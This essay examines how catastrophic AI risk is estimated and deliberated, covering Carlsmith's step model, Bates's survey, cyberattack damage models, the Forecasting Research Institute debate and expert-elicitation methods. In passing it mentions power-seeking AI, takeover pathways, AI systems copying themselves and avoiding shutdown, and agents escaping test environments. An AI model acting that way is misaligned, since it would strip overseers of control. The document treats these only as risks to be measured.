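Carlsmith's table has one number per step, but he could not have been sure of any of them. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and for each step the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The three are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. That makes eight equally likely cases:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Cases | Risk of catastrophe |
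|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same result as using 50% for every step. But the risk is below 1% in four of the eight cases and above 12.5% in only one, because a single low probability makes the product small however high the others are.

Suppose the product is the probability that alignment is hard in the earlier payoff table. If a minister has to choose today and follows expected value, only the mean of that probability matters. At the mean of 12.5%, safeguards are worth about 29, halting is worth 0 and proceeding is worth −37.5, so the minister chooses safeguards. The calculation would be the same if every case had a risk of exactly 12.5%.

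The spread matters when the minister can learn something before choosing. If researchers could find out which of the eight cases is true, the minister would halt if the risk were 72.9%, use safeguards if it were 8.1% and proceed if it were 0.9% or 0.1%. The expected payoff would rise from 29 to 65. Learning the truth about just one step would raise it to about 39. If the risk were 12.5% in every case, such research would have no value because the minister would learn nothing about the risk from it.

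A spread also matters under decision rules based on the worst plausible case. Someone following maximin expected utility across these eight cases would use the 72.9% and therefore halt.

### Bates's attempt to dissolve the risk

Bates, a health economist, applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's model for an essay contest. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as experts. He adapted the questions to assume that somebody builds human-level AI, drop the 2070 deadline, and separate out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

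When Bates pooled the answers to each question and multiplied the results, he got a risk of 18.7%. He then tried a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in such a large universe. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

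About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarised them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave **1.6%**. The same method gives 1.7% for the two advisers' estimates of 20% and 0.12%. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether it is.

The 1.6% is not a sound estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If about 5% of the cases have a risk of at least 50%, those cases alone add at least about 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is already more than 1.6%. A reader of the essay pointed out that the simple mean of the simulations is 9.65%. In the example with three steps, Bates's summary would give about 3%, when the true mean is 12.5%.

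The fall from 18.7% came partly from changes in how Bates averaged the answers, not just from adding uncertainty. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the simple means, so the simulation itself does not lower the mean. Bates had originally pooled each question's answers by their odds, which gives a higher figure than the simple mean when most answers are high and a few are low. Changing that method removed roughly half of the original figure, and choosing a geometric mean for the final step removed most of the rest.

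The method did solve a problem for the Fermi paradox. Imagine that God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, yet it would not be surprising to see none. Sandberg and his colleagues wanted to know how likely it is that nobody else is out there, and a wider spread of estimates raises that probability. For AI, the question is how likely the catastrophe is, and that probability is the mean of the distribution. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses Carlsmith's estimates to show that adding uncertainty to each step lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly moves the mean.

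Bates replies that people shouldn't rely on any single summary. He writes that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that ordered trousers to fit the average would sell none. If the risk is 1%, society might treat AI much as it treats natural pandemics, and if it is 50%, society might give up much of the economic benefit to avoid it. A plan designed for 10% may suit neither case. Bates is right if somebody can find out the true risk before the decision, but until somebody does, the minister has to act on the mean.

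The simulations combine the opinions of 42 people, so the half that fall below 3% represent half of the possible combinations of their answers rather than half of the ways the world might be. Bates accepts that his result depends on how well the survey reflects reality.

### Three ways to organise the work

Carlsmith wrote his model alone, and readers who disagreed with it had to redo the arithmetic themselves. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned it into an interactive program with about 150 parts. Users can adjust the six steps with sliders, compare their totals with the reviewers', and choose how much weight to give each reviewer. They can also add broader considerations that don't fit any step, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the way humans displaced other species, and decide how heavily to weigh them against the detailed model.

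MTAIR's members hope such models can help people agree about AI, as one did for disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with them. After modellers set out the assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which California made law. The example is encouraging, but AI is a harder case because its risks are less well understood than oil platforms.

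The model of AI risk has served mainly as a tool for discussion. At a workshop with research fellows, participants noticed two problems with it without needing better data. Some found that "alignment is hard" left open whether some safe systems would exist alongside dangerous ones. People might use those safe systems for defence, which would change the estimates for every later step. Others thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an odd milestone on the way to a takeover, since an AI system might gain power slowly and by legal means.

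Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a method that became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme and that engineers also use for nuclear power stations. An engineer can split a reactor into pumps, valves and generators, look up how often each fails, and calculate the chance that a sequence of failures damages the core. AI systems don't divide into parts like that, and a capable one might find a way to fail that nobody drew on the diagram. So Wisakanto and colleagues change the method in three places:

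- For the hazard analysis, assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, instead of starting from the dangers people usually mention.
- They trace risk pathways in both directions, from an aspect of the system to harm in society and back from a harm to its possible sources.
- They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and give likelihoods and severities in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide.

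The bands show uncertainty better than single figures do, but they widen when multiplied. If each of three steps has a likelihood between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator could use that range to rule out a risk of 5%, but not to tell whether the risk is above or below one in 10,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer the framework as a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can fill in, and the workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The pathways can also be useful without numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control, and looks for points on each pathway where someone could intervene. The pathway for biological weapons runs from a hazard (a model with the relevant knowledge)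 to an event (the release of a pathogen) to a consequence (mass death). Such a map can show that two safeguards protect the same step while another step has none.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters price written AI scenarios as insurers priced the car bomb in Atlanta. They also model the process mathematically and find that it works better when the writers and the underwriters are independent. Someone who has spent a month making a disaster believable is a poor judge of how likely it is, and someone who has to price disasters may prefer to imagine those that are easy to price.

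In the simplest version of their model, disasters arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose insurers have seen two AI incidents a year costing $50 million each, for a total of $100 million a year. The writers then describe a disaster that has never happened, and the underwriters give it a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and a cost of $500 billion. That adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. An insurer who used only past incidents would miss five-sixths of the $600 million total.

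Adding detail to a scenario makes the losses easier to estimate but the probability harder. The chance that a bomb of a given size explodes on a given corner on a given Tuesday is almost zero, but insurers need the chance of any similar event. Underwriters would have to decide how many similar events each scenario represents, and that decision could change the price more than any detail in the scenario. The terrorism exercise is a working precedent for estimating the losses, but using the whole process for frontier AI remains a proposal.

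### A model of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime gives modellers far more to work with, because criminals attack every day and many victims report it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each has four kinds of input:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

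In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the total would be about $51 million, roughly five times as much. A developer who tested only AI's effect on the success rate would see a rise from 2% to 3%.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They treat every step they include as necessary. They took the inputs for a world without useful AI from police and industry statistics and past cases, and asked a specialist to check each model.

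To add AI to the risk model, Murray and colleagues needed to connect test scores to crime. They used two sets of 40 tasks, hacking puzzles from Cybench and real software flaws from BountyBench. For selected tasks, experts estimated what each input to the risk model would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. Nine specialists each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts.

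In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems from late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the level without AI. A system that could solve every task raised it significantly further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four inputs accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

The sizes of the increases are much less certain. For ransomware, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were more than ten times the language model's. The language model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37.

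The human experts' results were also very skewed. A few extremely bad simulated outcomes pulled their mean total above the range covering the middle half of outcomes. An insurer needs the mean because it has to pay every claim, but the median would be more useful to a small business that wants to know what a typical year will look like.

Some inputs were weak. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Neither set of tasks tests whether AI can trick people, although deception is central to phishing. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. The comparisons are more useful. The design is too, because anyone can enter a newer system's test scores without asking the experts again, as long as the tasks are still hard enough to tell systems apart.

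### Where models go wrong

A catastrophe can also happen in a way the model leaves out. Carlsmith's steps describe AI systems that seek power, but participants in the MTAIR workshop pointed out that rapid social and technological change could end in catastrophe without any such system. His 5% is therefore only part of the total risk from AI. If other routes carried an independent risk of 3%, the total would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. The modellers respond by searching more systematically, with lists of hazards or teams of scenario writers. That will find more routes, but the completed list won't show how many are missing.

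Linked steps cause a larger error than most people expect. In the example with three steps, suppose one hidden fact, such as how well people understand AI systems, decides whether all three probabilities are 10% or all are 90%. The risk is then either 0.1% or 72.9%, and the mean is **36.5%** instead of 12.5%. Nothing about the individual steps has changed. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the general rule is:

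mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much the two tend to be high or low together. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" to such links. He also picked each answer from a random respondent, which separated answers that one person had given as a consistent set. Murray and colleagues avoid that by drawing all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert. This keeps the links in each expert's thinking, though all the experts may have missed the same link.

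People can also get a low overall probability by adding steps. Many are reluctant to give any step more than 90%, since that feels overconfident. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, and ten multiply to 35%, even if each step was almost certain given the earlier ones. Someone who thinks the whole chain is 90% likely has to give each of six steps more than 98%.

Carlsmith's critics, such as the AI researcher Nate Soares, would instead list the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs three things, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the mean risk of catastrophe is 87.5%, and the risk is above 99% in half of the cases. In this version, uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. Neither version is neutral, because Carlsmith's model leaves out other routes to disaster, and the critics' version leaves out the possibility that people survive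 without meeting every condition, as they arguably did with nuclear weapons.

Modellers can check whether splitting a risk into more steps lowers the total by building a shorter version and comparing. Bates merged Carlsmith's steps into four and found fewer cases of very low risk, but about the same geometric mean. He also asked his respondents for the overall risk directly. They gave 23.2%, against 18.7% from the steps, and the self-described experts gave 39.1%, against 29.6%. The direct estimates were higher, as you would expect if splitting lowers the total, but the differences are small compared with the range of views in the field.

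Some scepticism isn't about any particular step in the argument. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed with the specialists on many shorter-term questions about AI but still thought extinction far less likely. Some of them distrusted long abstract arguments about the future, which often turn out wrong in ways nobody foresaw. MTAIR lets users enter that distrust as a weight, much as Ord and his colleagues added a chance that an argument is flawed, but the choice of weight is also a matter of judgment.

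The remaining objection is that a model makes guesses look like measurements. A total of 9.15% has three digits, but none of the estimates behind it is based on a past catastrophe. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a word like "significant". Touzet and colleagues add that officials can't weigh a risk against its costs if they have a scenario but no likelihood. Someone who gives only a single figure for the risk has also made assumptions about the steps, but nobody else can check them.

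That reply is persuasive as long as people use the model to examine the assumptions. In Bates's survey, for example, more than half of the gap between the experts and the other respondents came from one question, whether an AI system that had gained some power could disempower all of humanity. The experts' pooled estimate was 76%, and the whole group's was 57%. People who want to settle that disagreement can study that question, whether or not they believe the 18.7%. The reply is much weaker when someone compares only the model's total with a legal limit.

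One commenter in the MTAIR discussion also warned against expecting the same kind of evidence for every step. Cowen had asked for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. The commenter answered that physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equation for whether a government will decide to build the bomb. Analysts use war games and expert judgment for that question. A model of AI catastrophe would likewise combine measurements of what systems can do with much rougher estimates of how companies and governments would respond, and readers need to know which inputs are measured and which are estimated.

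Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of likelihood with fixed guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. A reactor's designers, for example, may have to show that it would survive a specified accident, however unlikely. Nobody yet understands the internal workings of a frontier AI system well enough to give that kind of guarantee. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

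## How can experts who will not agree still deliberate usefully?

The two advisers' risk estimates, 20% and 0.12%, are the final median estimates of two real groups. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue for eight weeks about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in full, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, gives another account.

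### Eight weeks of argument

Specialists and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other about AI in the institute's 2022 tournament. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many of the participants had never properly encountered the case for worry. So for this project the institute picked people who could argue well. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

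Sceptics and concerned participants estimated the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse that leaves under a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk before they began. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

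| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

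Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two sides misunderstood each other, because each could list the other's main arguments in a survey at the end. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. This omission is serious because the sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

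Opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

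The next table compares a perfect crux, which Rosenberg and colleagues invented to explain the idea, with one of the best real ones. The real crux was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sceptic, explosive economic growth by 2030 | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
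| Invented worrier, same question | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Median sceptic, METR question | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Median concerned participant, METR question | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The invented pair start at 1% and 40%, but they will nearly agree in 2030 whatever happens, because they disagree only about how likely the growth is. The real groups also disagreed about how likely the event was, but learning whether it happened would leave them almost as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

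No question did much better, partly because a person with consistent credences can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. A sceptic at 0.1% had to think a large change of mind unlikely, giving at most a 10% chance of rising to 1% or more, because any higher chance would put their expected credence above 0.1%.

However, the size of a shift in percentage points is a poor measure of how useful an answer is to a decision. If METR did find those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That would close less than one point of the gap, but it would cross the 0.3% break-even probability for the less effective version of the $100 billion safety programme discussed earlier. If AI killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, just above the 1.2% at which the hypothetical halt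 was worth its cost. An official deciding which evidence to collect should therefore ask which answers would move someone's estimate across a threshold, even if the two sides would remain far apart.

The groups mostly needed different evidence to change their estimates. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned participants cared about progress in alignment. If most careful thinkers accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned participants' estimate would have dropped to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not have moved. Some popular topics, including whether US growth averages 4% and whether the US government requires testing before release, made no difference to the median person on either side.

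That last result doesn't mean testing is useless, because most participants seem to have treated each event as a clue about what the world would be like in 2030. A testing law might lower the risk but also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act, and the two effects could cancel out in a forecast. Anyone who wants to know whether a law would help has to ask that separately.

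### Why they stayed apart

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They disagreed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

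Agreement about the next thousand years doesn't help much with a decision this year, because someone who expects the danger in 2450 rather than 2045 can reasonably leave it to later generations. The two sides also still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors, with median forecasts of 1% and 32% for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The groups started from different precedents, and the sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned participants gave them more weight.

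A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes this explanation more plausible. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start with identical beliefs, all know each other's estimates, and all know that everyone is rational. The two groups knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of the other conditions failed. The paper calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic in practice.

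But "worldview" may overstate the difference. A reader of the institute's summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past, whatever their temperament, has to argue from theory because there are no historical examples. A third replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. That reader also thought the concerned participants had more to lose by changing their minds, since their work would be among the most important in history if they were right.

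The third reader has a point, but those forecasting records mostly concern questions that are settled within two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, though the specialists were closer, and one result about mathematics is weak evidence about extinction.

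### A panel of 272

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked many more people about many more risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

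The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals, and mostly rated only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. They also judged which groups and industries were most vulnerable and who was responsible for dealing with the risk.

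With no new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities came highest at 21.5%, falling to 12% with pragmatic precautions. A "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far from extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the sceptics' 0.12%. The experts also did not estimate how far the risks overlap, so we can't combine them into one overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 10%.

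The experts largely agreed that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable, and that governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI have most of the responsibility for acting. Saeri and colleagues counted an answer as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable".

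The experts didn't converge on how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues separate disagreements that are largely about facts, such as who is vulnerable, from those that are largely about values, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do. Better evidence could settle the first kind but not the second. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for the remaining disputes, though the 2023 results suggest that it would do more to explain them than to resolve them.

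The study's limits matter for anyone quoting the 21.5%. The panelists were specialists, who tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and each rated the dangers they had chosen to work on. Only 34 of them claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a testing law and another a voluntary code. They also didn't ask which precautions would work, which a minister needs to know when deciding how to spend a budget.

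### How to run an elicitation

Both projects are examples of expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and recording experts' judgments. The engineer Granger Morgan (2014) reviewed decades of such work in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*. He thinks it can help when a decision must be made before research can settle the question, but he warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. For example, officials who want to know how often AI agents escape from test environments should have someone count the escapes before they ask 200 people to estimate the rate.

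Morgan also insists that experts state probabilities as numbers. When science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability at which they would call something a "likely" cause of cancer, their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000. Panel members who agreed that an AI catastrophe was "unlikely" might also have very different probabilities in mind.

A careful elicitation usually follows these steps:

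1. **Define the quantity.** Someone who knew the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The 2023 project included a question about peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources. One participant said the answer depended so much on who was judging that any forecast was "essentially meaningless".
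2. **Train and brief the panel.** Practice questions with known answers show people how often the truth falls outside a range they were 90% sure of. Everyone should also read the best case for each side.
3. **Take private estimates.** The organisers ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to give too narrow a range. Morgan's interviewers then ask the expert to imagine that the truth lay outside the range and to explain how that happened.
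4. **Share the reasons.** The organisers circulate the estimates and arguments without names, so that nobody defers to the most senior person.
5. **Let people revise in private and say why.** Because the 2023 participants gave reasons, readers can tell that the fall from 25% to 20% owed more to the news than to the sceptics.
6. **Record the spread and the dissent.** The final report gives every estimate and the reasons of anyone far from the rest, as well as any average.

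### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weights

Protocols differ mainly in how people talk between estimates and whose estimates count most. RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to keep dominant personalities from swaying a group. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody has found out whether the last range was more accurate than the first, so the trial shows only that Delphi can bring experts' estimates closer together.

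The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also uses two rounds of private estimates but adds an open, facilitated discussion between them. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. The organisers then average the second estimates.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposes giving experts more or less weight according to how well they answer test questions from the same field. The organisers already know the answers to these questions or soon will. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each with 90% confidence, and only four contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so this one gets little or no weight. Among accurate experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight, because anyone could always be right by giving a useless range such as 0%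 to 100%.

| Method | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, it beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It wasn't consistently better than other structured methods | People may drift towards the middle without a good reason |
| IDEA | In a test with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, discussion improved estimates, and group averages almost always beat individuals | A confident speaker can still sway the discussion |
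| Cooke's weights | Colson and Cooke (2017) tested 33 studies on questions held back from the weighting. It beat equal weights in 26 on a score combining accuracy and narrowness | Test questions have to resemble the real one |

The advantage of Cooke's method over equal weights came from its narrower ranges, but Colson and Cooke found that equal weights were more accurate on the held-back questions. Narrow ranges are valuable to an engineer choosing the height of a dam, but they are less desirable when the main danger is overconfidence.

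Organisers could write test questions about AI, such as how many hours of work next year's models will be able to do unaided. The questions from 2023 will also serve as a test, since most can be scored by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust the most accurate forecasters about 2100. Forecasts about AI capabilities are probably good evidence on when powerful AI will arrive and weaker evidence on whether it would kill everyone. A panel could therefore use Cooke's weights for the question of timing and equal weights for the question of extinction.

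IDEA seems the best default for a panel with a few weeks. It is quicker than three rounds of Delphi by post or online form, and it lets members discover through discussion that they have been answering different questions. Delphi suits a panel of hundreds, or one whose members might face pressure from an employer over what they said.

### How a panel goes wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number you see. A question's format can cause it, as in the survey where a list of rare events lowered the median by a factor of 750,000. Feedback can too, because the chart of everyone's answers gives each expert a number to move towards. Anchoring shows when second estimates bunch around the first median and few people can say what changed their minds. An expert's own first answer can also be an anchor. To save time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers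 in later rounds, which also made it easier to leave them unchanged. Organisers can test for anchoring by showing half the panel the reasons without the numbers.

The choice of panel members can affect the result more than their deliberation does. The 2023 project had equal groups of concerned participants and sceptics, and averaging their final means of 23.8% and 0.46% gives about 12%. With five concerned participants and 17 sceptics, the average would have been about 6%, without anyone changing their mind. The institute chose equal groups to study a disagreement, so neither figure measures what experts in general believe. The Delphi panel was partly self-selected, since people could nominate themselves and only 20% of the experts whose invitations the researchers could track took part. A simple check is to recalculate the result without each group of recruits in turn and see how much it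 changes.

Shared sources can make a panel look more independent than it is, as with the 241 AI models. One sign is that the panel's members all cite the same three papers. A subtler sign appeared in 2023, when the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' estimate would have fallen to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but 11 people who defer to the same five do not provide 11 independent estimates. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites work warning that averaging the estimates of a panel that disagrees may overstate precision, and it favors keeping a set of probabilities.

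Conflicts of interest are harder to see. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, recommended participants for one side and suggested reading for the other. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis. Many Delphi panellists are also named as authors. None of this shows that anyone slanted their answers. If interests did affect the answers, estimates would differ by employer, and developers' staff might assign less responsibility to developers. Anonymity makes this difficult for outsiders to check, so organisers should publish results by type of employer wherever the groups are large enough to keep individuals from being identified. Only nine people on the Delphi panel said they worked for frontier AI companies, which is probably too few to report separately.

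### Agreeing on what to do

Morgan is wary of combining the judgments of experts who disagree about how the world works. He would rather run the analysis once with each expert's views and see whether the differences change the decision. A panel can do the same by asking each member how large the risk is and, separately, which measures they would support.

Suppose a panel of four considers the $100 billion safety programme and the $20 trillion halt from the earlier examples. Its record might look like this:

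| Member | Estimate of the risk | Programme | Halt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12% | Support | Oppose | The programme is worth its cost even at this risk |
| B | 1% | Support | Oppose | The halt costs slightly too much for the risk it removes |
| C | 10% | Support | Support | Both are worth their cost |
| D | 20% | Oppose | Support | The programme would remove almost none of the risk |

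A and C agree about the programme even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 80. C and D have fairly similar estimates but disagree about the programme, so showing D more evidence of danger would not help. B would change sides on the halt if its downsides were slightly smaller. If the panel reported only its average estimate of about 8%, the minister would learn none of this and might assume that everyone supported the halt.

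The record should also state what would change each vote. D might support the programme if a pilot project worked, and A might support the halt if METR found the abilities described in the 2023 question. The minister then knows that the programme has three votes, that the vote on the halt is evenly split, and that these two pieces of evidence are worth obtaining.

One of the real sceptics came close to this kind of agreement, writing of a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and a 25% chance that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". The sceptic thought the policy response should be the same in either case. That is promising, but people who agree that a risk is too high may still want different things done about it, so a panel has to vote on named measures with stated costs. It also has to let members vote no, because a chair who is keen to announce an agreement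 can weaken a measure until nobody objects. A unanimous recommendation that wouldn't require anyone to do anything differently is a sign that this has happened.

### Who else should be in the room

Experts on AI have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council proposed an "analytic-deliberative process" for such decisions. Analysis means using systematic methods, such as measurement and modelling, to answer questions of fact. Deliberation means that officials, specialists and the people affected discuss and weigh the issue together. The committee's main point was that the discussion should decide what the analysts study, and their results should feed back into the discussion, as many times as necessary. Agencies therefore shouldn't finish the analysis first and then hold a meeting to explain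 it.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether hospitals may let an AI agent order drugs. The analysts plan to measure how often it orders the wrong dose. At the first meeting, a nurse says that at night one pharmacist checks the orders for the whole hospital, so a burst of errors at 3 a.m. would be far more dangerous than the same number spread over a day. The analysts then measure how errors cluster and find that bursts are rare but happen after software updates. At the second meeting, a patients' group asks for updates only on weekday mornings. The participants can adopt this rule while still disagreeing about the average error rate, and no estimate of that rate would have led them to it.

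The process also suits the disagreements that the Delphi panel couldn't settle, such as whether developers or governments should bear more of the responsibility. Patients, workers and taxpayers have as much standing on that question as AI researchers. But in a wider group, volunteers can't attend every meeting as the staff of well-funded companies can, and future generations can't take part at all. Members of the public may also be no better than experts at imagining a catastrophe that has never happened.

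The most obvious objection is that deliberation takes time, and a frontier AI release may be days away. The committee accepted that the effort should fit the decision, and a small version of the process is better than none. A regulator with six weeks could hold the first meeting before the analysts start work and the second when they have draft results. If there is time for only one meeting, it should be the first, when the analysts can still change the question.

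## How do AI developers and regulators decide under this uncertainty now?

A good expert panel needs weeks, but a developer with a launch date may have only days. Frontier developers mostly decide using safety frameworks, which are published rules for what safeguards a given capability or risk triggers. Most of these rules concern what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies did not seem to set any limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

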